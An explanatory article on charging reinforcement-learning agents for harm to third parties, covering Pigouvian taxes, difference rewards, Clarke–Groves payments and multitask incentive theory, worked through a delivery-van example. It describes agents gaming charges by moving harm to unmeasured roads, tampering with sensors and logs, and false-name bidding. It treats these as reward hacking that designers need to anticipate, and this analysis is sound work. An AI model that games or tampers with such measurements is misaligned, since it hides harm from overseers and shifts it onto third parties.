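# How learning agents game charges for the harm they do to others

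## Charging an agent for the harm it does to others

A learning agent is a computer program that acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to repeat whatever raised that number. Such an agent can serve its owner well and still hurt other people, because their losses do not enter its reward. One remedy is to deduct a charge for the harm from the reward. Economists developed this idea for factories and landowners long before anyone tried it on software, and their reasoning carries over easily. If the charge equals the loss to the people harmed, the agent should learn to avoid harm just as it learns to avoid anything else that lowers its reward.

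However, the agent learns to reduce the charge. Someone must compute that charge from a measurement, a baseline and a price, and any of these can make it differ from the actual harm. An agent that finds such a difference can lower its charge while doing as much harm as before, or more. Few researchers have tested this directly on trained agents. Most of what is known comes from theorems, simulations of simplified agents, and evidence about people and firms that face taxes and penalties. The evidence about people and firms is only suggestive for software.

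### Learning agents and externalities

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that produces such agents. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it tries different ones, and the training algorithm makes those that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. Training usually aims to maximize total reward over a long period, so an agent can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, as a chess program does when it gives up a pawn. This matters because some charges depend on what the agent did last month.

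An externality is a harm or benefit that an agent's action brings to others and that its own reward does not reflect. The standard example is pollution. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) explains that a polluting firm weighs its own costs and profits but ignores what its neighbours pay in health care or lose in tourism, so it produces more than it would if it bore those costs itself. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies nearly the same definition to reinforcement learning. An externality can be a benefit, as when one firm's research adds to knowledge that every firm can use, but the problems with charges mostly concern harm. A third party is anyone who bears an externality without having agreed to it.

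### The Pigouvian charge

The remedy is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who collected cases of what he called "incidental uncharged disservices" to third parties in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920: rabbits from one man's game preserve overrun his neighbour's land, a new factory spoils a residential quarter, and motor cars wear out the roads. Pigou wrote of a gap between the private and the social product of an investment. He did not use the word "externality", as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. He argued that a better contract between buyer and seller cannot close the gap, because the injured person is not a party to it. The state can close it by taxing the harmful activity, or by paying a subsidy where the side effect is a benefit.

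*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) states the tax in its modern form, as a charge on each unit of an activity equal to the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit does to others. A Pigouvian charge on a learning agent is a payment, or a deduction from its reward, that aims to equal the harm. The money need not reach the victims, because the charge works by changing the agent's incentives.

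The main alternative to a charge is bargaining. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the affected parties can sometimes settle an externality among themselves, but Helbling lists demanding conditions for this: clear property rights, cheap negotiation, and no uncertainty or private information about who does what. People who live beside a road that a routing program has just started using will rarely meet these conditions. So a designer has to set the charge, and that designer can be an engineer, a platform, a regulator or another program.

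Hua and colleagues built a designer of the last sort, a "tax planner" that is itself a learning agent. It observes the full state of a simulated world and every agent's action, then sets tax and allowance rates. Its reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. In experiments with trained agents on Escape Room and Cleanup, two standard test games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off, the method produced higher total welfare than the methods they compared it with. The result is encouraging for charges in general, but it is weaker evidence for charges outside a simulator, where no designer sees every action.

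### The difference reward

Engineers who design systems of many cooperating agents arrived at a close relative of the Pigouvian charge from another direction. They wanted to reward each agent for its own contribution to a common result. Write z for the actions of all the agents together and G(z) for the total welfare those actions produce. The difference reward of agent i is total welfare with the agent's action minus total welfare with that action replaced by a default:

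D_i = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by a default)

The default might be "do nothing" or "stay at the depot". In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert call a reward of this form the Wonderful Life Utility. They show that it is "factored" whatever default the designer picks, meaning that any action by the agent that raises its reward also raises total welfare. This holds because the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent did.

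The difference reward and the Pigouvian charge are the same idea in different notation. Total welfare is the agent's own reward plus the welfare of everyone else, so the difference reward is the agent's own gain over the default plus its effect on everyone else, also compared with the default. When that effect is a loss, a perfect Pigouvian charge would deduct exactly that amount. Any problem with the measurement or the comparison in one scheme can therefore also arise in the other.

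The designer could instead reward every agent with G itself. That reward is also factored, but in a large system so many other agents affect G that an agent can hardly detect its own influence. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 very simple learning agents, each of which decided whether to include its faulty measuring device in a group. The goal was to make the group's average error as small as possible. Over 1,000 runs, agents that received G had difficulty learning. The best results came from a variant of the difference reward that replaces the fixed default with an average over the agent's possible moves.

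The second term of the formula has to be estimated, because it describes events that never happened. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) note in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that this typically takes a simulator, with a separate run for each agent, and that a suitable default action is hard to choose in many applications. Their method instead trains a neural network to predict the value of each alternative action, so it needs neither a simulator nor a default action. It beat comparable methods in experiments with agents trained on StarCraft combat. But the comparison then depends on the network's predictions, which have errors of their own.

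### The parts of a charge

Most charges on harm, and difference rewards too when one reads them as charges, fit a single pattern:

charge = price × (measured harm − baseline)

A charge is calculated from the harm that is measured, which is seldom all of the harm. Pigou mentions the British petrol duty and motor-car licence tax, which paid for the roads, as an application of his principle "in a very incomplete and partial manner". They were incomplete because the petrol a car uses is only a rough guide to the damage it does to the road surface, and the licence fee is the same however much the car is driven. Newer proposals have the same difficulty. *The AI Layoff Trap* concedes that its tax on automating jobs poses a practical challenge, because the authorities must observe how much each firm automates.

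The baseline is the level of harm or welfare against which the designer measures the agent's effect. It can be zero, the agent's record from last year, or a forecast of what would have happened without the agent. A fixed baseline changes how much the agent pays but not which action it chooses, because it shifts the bill by the same amount whatever the agent does. This no longer holds if the agent can move the baseline. Depending on the scheme, an agent whose harm falls below the baseline may receive a payment.

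The price turns a unit of measured harm, such as a minute of delay to other drivers, into a deduction from reward. A moderately wrong price need not cause a large loss. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, the welfare loss grows with the square of the gap between the private and the social incentive, so a tax that closes 90% of the gap removes 99% of the loss. This theorem applies to firms that choose only how much to automate, so it doesn't cover every way that an agent with other means of lowering its charge can respond to a wrong price.

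Finally, the designer usually has to discover the right price and needs a rule for updating it as evidence comes in. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a designer and an agent that learn at the same time. The designer first estimates which payments will change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Helou proves that average welfare approaches the best attainable level if the agent explores enough and learns reasonably well, and illustrates the result with simulations. The paper also cites a model by Wu and colleagues in which the agent distorts what the designer learns by misreporting or producing misleading observations. Once the price depends on the agent's behaviour, the agent has a reason to act in ways that influence future prices.

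### A delivery agent with two roads

Suppose an agent plans trips for a delivery company. It can send a van along a main road, send it along a side street, or leave it at the depot. Each trip by the main road does harm worth 4 to other people. Each trip by the side street, where the houses stand closer, does harm worth 6. The side street is also slower and costs the company an extra 1 in driving. A trip by the main road is worth v to the company after ordinary expenses, in the same units.

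| Choice | Reward without a charge | Harm to others | Reward after a charge for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main road | v | 4 | v − 4 |
| Side street | v − 1 | 6 | v − 7 |

Without a charge, the agent prefers the main road, which saves it 1, and makes every trip for which v is above zero. Some of those trips should not happen. For example, a trip worth 3 to the company does 4 units of harm to other people, a net loss of 1.

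If the designer charges for all the harm, with a price of 1 and a baseline of zero, the main road is still the best route, now by 3 instead of 1. A trip worth 10 goes ahead and leaves the company 6. A trip worth 3 would now lose the agent 1, so the van stays at the depot, as it does for any trip worth less than 4. The last column of the table is also the change in total welfare from each choice, so it is the difference reward with "stay at the depot" as the default. The agent therefore does what a planner acting in everyone's interest would want.

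This result requires the designer to know about every trip. In the example, only the main road has a sensor. The side street is an unmeasured channel, a route by which harm reaches others without being counted in the charge.

### Gaming, tampering and honest reduction

Suppose the delivery agent halves its bill by dropping the trips worth less than 4 or by switching to quieter vans. This is an honest reduction because the harm has fallen along with the charge, which is the purpose of the scheme.

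Gaming means lowering the charge without a matching fall in the harm. Suppose the sensor counts vehicles, but the damage to the road depends on their weight. An agent that packs two loads into one heavy van halves its bill and may wear out the road as fast as before. Gaming can also be partial. If the charge falls by 4 and the harm falls by 1, gaming accounts for the other 3. In all these cases, the sensor and the billing program work as the designer built them.

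Tampering means altering the sensor, record or calculation that produces the charge. A delivery agent would be tampering if it blocked the roadside sensor or deleted trips from the log. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws nearly the same line. It separates the reward an agent observes from the reward its designer intended, and reserves "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the observed reward, whether on the program that computes it or on the information that goes in. It expressly excludes "gaming" of a reward function. Its definition of tampering is somewhat wider than the one above, as it includes influence on the human feedback from which a system learns its reward function. The distinction between tampering and gaming matters in practice because a locked sensor and a secure log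 protect against tampering but do nothing about the heavy van.

People were gaming such calculations long before computer programs were. Pigou saw a danger that Irish tenants, whose rents were revised by the courts, would let their farms decline in the hope of a lower rent. The rent was not a charge for harm, but it too depended on a measurement that the payer could influence, because the courts often looked to evidence of what the farm was producing in the fifteenth year. Pigou repeats a case from a Professor Bonn in which two brothers split a farm into shares of equal value. The good farmer won a rent reduction of 7½ per cent and the bad one 17½ per cent. This single case doesn't show how common the practice was or whether the second brother neglected his land on purpose, but either way the court's method gave him a larger reduction for neglecting it.

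Purpose matters even less with a learning agent, because gaming needs only optimisation. An agent that tries a heavy van during training and receives more reward for it will use heavy vans more often, whether or not it represents the sensor, the charge or the people along the road. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay mainly about one common family of training algorithms, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent cares about or even considers. Everitt and colleagues, who analyse when agents have an incentive to tamper, leave open how much causal reasoning an agent needs to act on that incentive, and quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". Calling a behaviour gaming therefore describes its effect on the charge and the harm, without implying deceit.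 Gaming is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as specified while doing badly at what the designer wanted.

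## When a charge leaves nothing to gain from gaming it

In theory, a designer can build a charge that no agent can game. If the agent's reward is factored, the agent gains nothing by lowering its charge while the harm stays the same. Tumer and Wolpert derive such rewards from a theorem, not from experiments. The theorem's conditions are strict, and most ways of gaming a charge violate one of them.

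### Why the subtraction does no damage

Start with total welfare G and subtract any amount B that does not depend on the agent's own move. Write a and b for two moves that the agent could make, and o for the moves of everyone else. The agent's gain from choosing a instead of b is then:

reward(a) − reward(b) = [G(a, o) − B(o)] − [G(b, o) − B(o)]

reward(a) − reward(b) = G(a, o) − G(b, o)

B cancels, so total welfare rises by exactly as much as the agent's reward. In the difference reward, B is the welfare that would result from the agent's default action. The same holds if B is a flat fee or zero.

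The proof covers only changes by one agent while everyone else's moves stay fixed. Suppose two companies each plan a night trip worth 2 along the same street. Either van alone wakes the residents, a harm of 6, and a second van adds no further harm. Total welfare is −2 if both vans go, −4 if one goes and 0 if neither does. When both go, each company's difference reward is −2 − (−4) = 2, so neither wants to stop, although total welfare would be higher if both did. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that when every agent is making its best move given the others' moves, no agent can raise welfare by changing its own move alone, but several agents changing together might.

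### Learnability

A factored reward is of little use if the agent cannot tell which of its moves raised it. Tumer and Wolpert measure this with a quantity that they call learnability. In simplified form, for two moves 1 and 2:

learnability = |average reward after move 1 − average reward after move 2| ÷ √(average variance of the reward for a given move)

The numerator is the effect of the agent's own choice, and the denominator is the noise, mostly from other agents, that remains when the agent's move stays the same. Tumer and Wolpert report a proof that, with suitable scaling, a reward with higher learnability for every pair of moves leads the agent to better choices on average.

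In the delivery van example, switching from the side street to the main road raises total welfare by 3. Suppose 99 other vans also affect welfare, each by an amount that varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. If the agent receives G itself, the noise from those vans has a standard deviation of about 30, so the learnability is about 0.1. The agent would need about a hundred trips on a route before the noise in its average reward shrank to 3, the size of the effect. A difference reward subtracts the other vans' contributions, which removes the noise entirely in this example.

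The Wonderful Life Utility is the difference reward with a fixed default. The Aristocrat Utility instead subtracts the average welfare over all the moves the agent could have made. Suppose welfare is 0 if the agent stays at the depot, 6 if it takes the main road and 3 if it takes the side street. With the depot as default, the Wonderful Life rewards are also 0, 6 and 3. With equal weights on the three moves, the average is 3 and the Aristocrat rewards are −3, 3 and 0. The gaps between the moves are the same, so the main road earns the most under both rewards. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, the Aristocrat Utility has the highest learnability of any reward of this form. It is harder to compute, however, because it requires an average over every alternative, while the Wonderful Life Utility needs only one comparison per agent.

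In their simulations, the Aristocrat reward's lead over a simple search program grew with the number of agents, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000 of them. The Wonderful Life reward did not improve in this way with more agents, but it can still be far better than a shared reward. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, gave 20 agents the task of packing one item each into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, learning agents with the Wonderful Life reward used 3.52 bins on average, against 7.84 for agents that were all rewarded for the team's result. The Wonderful Life agents came within one bin of the best solution in 64% of runs, and the agents with the shared reward never did.

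The choice of default affects learning even though it doesn't affect alignment. In another simulation, Wolpert and colleagues had 100 agents choose music formats, with each agent's satisfaction depending on its friends' choices, its own taste and the price. One default assumed that the agent chose no format, and another that it chose every format. They report that the second outperformed the first by a factor of more than 100. Since both rewards are factored, the gap must come from how easily the agents could learn from them.

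### Clarke and Groves payments

Economists reached the same formula through mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good collective outcomes when people are self-interested and have private information. An auctioneer wants to give each item to whoever values it most, but bidders may lie about what an item is worth to them. Theodore Groves proposed paying each participant the total value that everyone else gets from the outcome, minus an amount that the participant's own report cannot change. Including the value they get from the outcome themselves, each participant receives G − B, where G is everyone's total value and B is the amount subtracted. Participants do best by reporting honestly, because the auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest reported total, and an honest report makes that total the one the participant wants to maximise.

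Edward Clarke's version sets B at the best total the others could have reached without the participant. Each participant then pays for the loss its presence causes everyone else, which is a Pigouvian charge. Wolpert and colleagues describe their "no format at all" reward as "essentially the game-theory Groves mechanism". Clarke's rule recalculates the whole outcome without the participant, whereas the difference reward leaves the other agents' moves as they were. On a road network, Clarke's rule would let other drivers change route once the van had gone, and the difference reward would keep them on their old routes. Both subtractions are safe because neither depends on what the agent does.

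Wolpert and Tumer (1999) point out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that a designer who builds all the agents sets their whole "psychology" and so does not need rules that elicit the truth. A regulator can only add a charge to the existing rewards of agents that already serve somebody else. But to set that charge, the regulator needs to know only the harm to others. It does not have to know that a trip is worth 10 to the delivery company, because that value is already in the agent's reward.

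### What the theorem takes for granted

G has to include all harm to third parties. If it leaves out harm on the side street, the reward is still factored, but with respect to the wrong total, and the agent will move harm to where nobody counts it.

The agent must not be able to affect B, even through its earlier actions. The proof compares two moves at a single moment, but an agent that acts for months can change the circumstances from which the designer later calculates B.

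The designer also has to calculate the counterfactual correctly, but an error that is the same for every choice matters much less than one that varies with the choice. Suppose the designer believes that welfare would have been −2 with the van at the depot, when in truth it would have been 0. Every choice then earns 2 too much, so the agent still picks the right one, though the company might care about the extra 2 if it could leave the scheme. Now suppose the error depends on the route. The designer puts welfare without the van at 0 when the van takes the main road and at −4 when it takes the side street, perhaps by blaming some of the van's noise on other traffic. The main road still earns v − 4, but the side street now earns v − 7 + 4 = v − 3, so the agent switches to the more harmful route.

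Finally, the party that pays has to be the party that decides. This fails when one decision-maker can appear in the accounts as several.

### One agent under two names

Suppose an auctioneer sells two items under Clarke's rule. A rival values the pair at 8 and has no use for one item alone. An agent values each item at 5 and the pair at 10. If the agent bids under its own name, it wins both items and pays 8, which is what the rival loses.

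Suppose the agent instead registers under two names, each of which bids 5 for one item. Together they still outbid the rival. Without the first name, the rival would have won the pair, and everyone else would have received a total value of 8. With it, everyone else receives 5, the value of the other item to the second name. The first name pays the difference, 3, and so does the second.

| How the agent bids | What it pays | What the rival loses |
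|---|---|---|
| One name, 10 for the pair | 8 | 8 |
| Two names, 5 for each item | 3 + 3 = 6 | 8 |
| Two names, 8 for each item | 0 + 0 = 0 | 8 |

Makoto Yokoo and other auction theorists call this false-name bidding. The last row shows that it can change who wins as well as save money. If each name offers 8, each appears to do the others no harm, because the remaining name's bid already equals the rival's. An agent that values each item at only 1 could therefore take both for free, although the rival values them at 8. The theorem does not apply here because the B in each name's payment depends on the other name's bid, and the same agent chooses both bids.

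The example of the two vans at night has the same structure. If one company owns both vans and the designer treats them as one agent, the trips are worth 4 and do harm worth 6, so the company keeps both vans at the depot. If the company registers each van separately, the designer calculates each van's charge as if the other were on the street anyway. Each van then adds no harm, so the charge is zero, and the company earns 4 while the residents lose 6. To prevent this, the designer has to know which accounts share an owner and calculate their effect together, which is difficult if opening an account or running another copy of a program costs almost nothing. These results are calculated from the payment rules, not observed in trained agents. In the learning experiments described below, the researchers fixed the number of agents and did not let any of them register twice.

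### Learning the counterfactual

Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, estimates the counterfactual with a neural network called a "critic". The critic predicts the team's long-run reward from the full state of the game and everyone's actions. For each agent, COMA averages the critic's predictions over the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take them, and subtracts this average from the prediction for the action it did take. The result has the form of an Aristocrat reward. Foerster and colleagues prove that subtracting the average does not change the expected direction of learning, and that COMA converges to a local optimum under standard assumptions, including a suitably accurate critic.

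On four StarCraft battle maps, COMA's trained agents averaged win rates of 47% to 87%, depending on the map. Win rates were 4 to 10 percentage points lower for agents trained with a similar critic but an ordinary baseline instead of the counterfactual one. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on three of the four maps, so the advantage is plausible but not large. All the agents shared one reward, and they could not harm any third party.

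A critic is hard to train because it has to predict future rewards as well as the immediate one. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) instead train a model of the immediate reward alone. They use the observed reward as the first term of the difference reward and the model only for the subtracted term. They argue that errors in the model cannot bias learning, for the same reason that B is harmless in the theorem.

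That argument works for single-step tasks but can fail in longer ones, because the agent's present action changes the situations in which later comparisons are made. Suppose an action now leads to a loss of 10 at the next step, whatever the agent does then. The comparison at that step is −10 minus −10, or zero, so the loss never counts against the action that caused it. COMA avoids this because its critic predicts long-run reward and the comparison is made only at the present step.

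Castellini and colleagues tested their method on two small grid games, with ten training runs for each setting. In one game, a team of rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks. The agents always learned good behaviour with exact difference rewards. With the learned model, they did equally well in a team of three but worse in larger teams. In the other game, predators followed a randomly moving prey, and the learned model performed about as well as the exact version. COMA did worse in this game than agents that learned independently when the team had five or eight members, which suggests that a poor estimate of an agent's contribution can be worse than no estimate.

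Castellini and colleagues' analysis of the errors suggests why. In the rover game with larger teams, the reward model was much less reliable on randomly drawn combinations of states and actions than on those the agents had produced. Counterfactuals often involve actions that the agent seldom takes, so the model has few examples of them. The researchers also added artificial noise to the rewards used to calculate the subtracted term. Symmetric noise mostly cancelled out, but deleting some reward values distorted the result considerably, especially in the rover game.

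Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, start from what happened and change only the agent's action. Their counterfactual world model predicts how the actual day would have gone if the van had taken the other route, whereas an ordinary world model would generate a new day with new weather and traffic. The counterfactual can be easier to predict when the surroundings are complicated and the agent's own effect is simple. Using the same day also removes much of the luck from the comparison.

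Researchers tested a learned counterfactual model on simulated teams in which every agent had to match its action to a number it had seen, and all of them shared a penalty for the team's total error. Comparing each action with three true alternatives would take one real run plus three more for every agent, or 31 runs for a team of ten. The model needs only the one real run. In six trials, it was easier to train than an ordinary world model, even with many agents, and led to better behaviour than the competing methods for the same number of real runs.

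Several counterfactual models can fit the same data, giving the same frequency of each outcome after each action but different predictions of what would have happened on a particular occasion. Kim and colleagues prove that learning is unbiased with any of these models, provided its counterfactuals are exact, and that the choice of model affects only the amount of noise. The charge for a particular trip could therefore depend on which model the designer picked, but the average incentive would not. Their experiments did not include a tax or harm to outsiders.

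### A tax planner that sees everything

LOPT, the tax planner that Hua and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, finds its tax rates by trial and error and does not calculate a counterfactual for each agent. Its inputs are the state of the game, every agent's actions and reward, and the balance of a "bank" that holds unspent taxes.

In Escape Room, one agent earns 10 by opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Hua and colleagues trained teams of two, with one lever-puller needed, and teams of three, with two needed. Ordinary selfish learners failed completely. The tax planner taxed the agent that opened the door and rewarded those that pulled the lever. With it, the agents reached the best possible total and finished the game in a single step. The paper gives the best totals as 8 for two agents and 9 for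 three, but its payoffs imply the reverse: 10 − 1 = 9 and 10 − 2 = 8.

In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing unless someone clears waste, which earns nothing. Hua and colleagues ran two agents on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares and five agents on a map of 18 × 25. They report learning curves rather than final scores, and describe the total reward with two agents as near-optimal on both maps. Several competing methods also came close to optimal on the 7 × 7 map, but some did much worse on the 10 × 10 map. In a sample game with five agents, one became a full-time cleaner, two divided their time between cleaning and picking, and two only picked apples. The two that only picked paid heavy taxes, and the full-time cleaner received a large allowance.

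These experiments on trained agents show that a planner can learn useful charges when the theorem's main conditions hold. Everyone affected was a player whose reward the planner could see, so G was complete by construction. The agents also could not appear under a second name.

The formulas in the paper need correcting before anyone uses them to set a charge. They define an agent's externality as the shortfall in total welfare, which is the best attainable total minus the total that results from the agent's action, and add it to the agent's reward. The delivery trip is worth 3 to the company and does harm worth 4, so it brings the total to −1. The best total is 0, with the van at the depot, so the shortfall is 1. As printed, the formula would raise the agent's reward for this harmful trip from 3 to 4. A proof in the paper's appendix requires the adjustment to be negative, so the plus sign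 is presumably a slip.

Reversing the sign is not enough, because the agent would then receive 3 − 1 = 2 and would still make the trip. The shortfall already includes the company's gain of 3, so adding the agent's own reward counts that gain twice. The correct charge is the harm to others alone, which leaves the agent with 3 − 4 = −1.

The experimental results do not depend on this formula, because the planner found its rates by trial and error. But the claim that it learned the optimal Pigouvian tax is weaker than it looks, because the supporting proof leaves out the agents' influence on one another and the implementation limits the tax to between 0 and 100% of what the agent earned at that step. A planner with this limit cannot deduct 4 from a trip that earned 3, although it could still pay the agent to stay at the depot.

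### What estimation error does to the guarantee

When rewards are calculated exactly, any gain in a factored reward is a gain in welfare. If the calculated reward for each move may be wrong by up to e in either direction, a move that scores higher than another can be worse for total welfare by up to 2e. Small errors may not change the agent's choice. The main road is better than the side street by 3, so the agent still chooses it as long as the error on each route is below 1.5.

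As in the depot example, an error in the subtracted term does no damage if the error is the same whatever the agent does. But in a charge on harm, the uncertain quantity is usually the harm itself, which is part of G and depends on the agent's action. An error in estimating the harm changes which action gives the agent the highest reward.

Average accuracy is not much protection either, because the agent does not choose its actions at random. If it can pick from thousands of routes of roughly equal merit, the one with the highest calculated reward will probably be one whose harm the model underestimates, and training makes the agent use that route more often. Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the bias that a learned counterfactual model can cause. The limit shrinks with more training data and grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from the behaviour in that data. If some situations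 become four times as common as they were in the data, the limit can double.

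## Moving harm to where it is not measured

Suppose the only sensor is on the main road. The delivery agent now pays a charge of 4 for each trip there, while taking the side street adds only 1 in driving costs. The agent therefore moves its vans to the side street. This saves it 3 per trip but raises the harm to other people from 4 to 6.

The table gives the agent's choice and the resulting change in total welfare for three trips.

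| Value of the trip | No charge | Charge on the main road only | Charge on both roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Main road: −3.5 | Depot: 0 | Depot: 0 |
| 3 | Main road: −1 | Side street: −4 | Depot: 0 |
| 10 | Main road: 6 | Side street: 3 | Main road: 6 |

If only the main road has a charge, the agent takes the side street and still earns 3 − 1 = 2 from the trip worth 3. Total welfare then falls by 4 instead of 1.

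The partial charge does some good because it stops trips worth less than 1, which are no longer profitable by either road. Stopping each one saves between 3 and 4, but each trip that moves to the side street causes a loss of 3. If trips of every value from 0 to 10 are equally common, out of every ten trips the charge stops one, for an average gain of 3.5, and moves nine, for a total loss of 27.

### When a partial charge does net damage

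For anything the agent moves to an unmeasured channel:

change in total welfare = fall in measured harm − rise in unmeasured harm − cost of the move

For a van that switches roads, the total is 4 − 6 − 1 = −3. The agent ignores the 6, so it compares a saving of 4 with a cost of 1 and switches.

A partial charge therefore lowers welfare when the harm it displaces, plus the cost of displacing it, exceeds the harm it prevents. This can happen even when the displaced harm is smaller than the original harm. If a trip by the side street did harm of 3.5, the switch would reduce total harm by 0.5, but the company would spend 1 more on the longer route, so welfare would fall by 0.5.

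A smaller charge would work better in this example. If the charge on the main road is 0.9, avoiding it costs more than paying it, so the vans stay on the main road. The agent still drops every trip worth less than 0.9. Raising the charge above 1 stops very few more trips and sends all the others down the side street. As long as the side street has no sensor, the best charge on the main road is just under 1, about a quarter of the harm done there.

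### Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model

Economists met the same problem in the theory of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they can measure output well, because most jobs involve several tasks and a reward for one changes how much effort workers put into the others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

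In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks at some personal cost. The employer cannot see the effort, only a noisy measure of its results, and pays a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of that measure. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much work on one task adds to the strain of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure. For an agent that does not mind risk, r is zero and the formula becomes:

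α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The best incentive is therefore the value of the measured task minus the value of whatever it displaces. If each unit of measured harm an agent avoids adds half a unit of unmeasured harm, the best charge is half the measured harm. If it adds one and a half units, the best charge is negative, and the designer should pay the agent to leave the harm where it is. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a negative incentive for a useful task can be optimal. The delivery example has a different best charge because the agent switches roads all at once, while effort in the model shifts gradually.

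All this applies when the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes the other harder. When they are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the best incentive is stronger than the measured task alone would justify. If the delivery company responds to a charge on the main road by buying quieter vans, people on the side street benefit too, so the designer should charge more than 4.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, about a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and helpful. Without any care, the job is worthless. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without extra pay and can spend each hour on speed or on care. On a fixed wage, the builder divides those hours as the owner asks. Even the smallest bonus for speed leads the builder to put every hour into speed.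 The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

Some evidence from firms fits the model. In fast food, the owner of a franchised restaurant typically keeps at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a similar restaurant owned by the chain usually receives no bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee also gains or loses with the long-run value of the business, so a strong incentive to sell does not lead the franchisee to neglect that value. The salaried manager has no such stake. The theory can explain this pattern, but the pattern does not rule out other explanations.

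The case for weak incentives depends on how the agent behaves with no incentive at all. The builder takes some care without extra pay, but a learning agent has no such goodwill. The delivery agent starts on the less harmful road only because it is cheaper. If the side street had been cheaper, the vans would have used it from the start, and weakening the charge on the main road would have achieved nothing. The designer would then need a sensor on the side street or a rule against driving there. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard such rules as a substitute for incentives where performance is hard to measure.

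### What stronger optimisation does

The agent in the delivery example has only two roads, which limits the damage per trip. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much worse things can get when an agent has many options and pursues an incomplete objective as far as it can.

The model describes the world by a list of attributes that people value, such as the company's profit, quiet on the main road and quiet on the side street. More of each is always better, but resources are limited, and lowering one attribute frees resources to raise another. The designer gives the agent a proxy, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. For example, profit minus a charge for noise on the main road leaves out quiet on the side street.

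They prove in Theorem 1 that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and raise its score, so it would not yet have settled. The lowest level of an attribute may be tolerable, so this is not always a disaster.

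Theorem 2 gives the condition under which pursuing an incomplete proxy, one that omits some of the attributes that affect welfare, ends in disaster. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. For any level of welfare, however low, one of the possible states that are at least that good has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to score higher. An agent that pursues the proxy to its limit therefore ends up below that level of welfare. This holds for any incomplete proxy and any method of optimisation, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which loss is not guaranteed.

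Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the welfare gained from spending one more unit of resources on it. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Trading the side street's quiet for quiet on the main road might be worthwhile at first, when the main road is very noisy, but the agent keeps doing it long after it stops being worthwhile.

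They illustrate this with a simulated platform that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. For example, a platform might start with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If it optimises only revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. In the paper's simulation, the total also rises and then falls, eventually below its starting level, whichever pair the designer puts in the proxy.

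However, the loss in this example is limited. Because of the squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources, whereas Theorem 2 assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some. Under a real charge, too, the loss can be unlimited only if the unmeasured harm is unlimited. If the agent has a fixed number of vans, for example, there is a limit to how noisy the side street can become. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that loss is no longer guaranteed if the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if the designer can revise the proxy or switch the agent off in time.

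### Counting every harm, but at the wrong rate

Putting a sensor on every road solves the problem only if the second sensor registers enough of the harm. Suppose the designer also charges for harm on the side street, but the sensor there registers only 2 of the 6 units. The agent earns v − 4 by the main road and v − 1 − 2 = v − 3 by the side street, so it still takes the side street. It returns to the main road only when the sensor registers more than 3 units, half of the harm.

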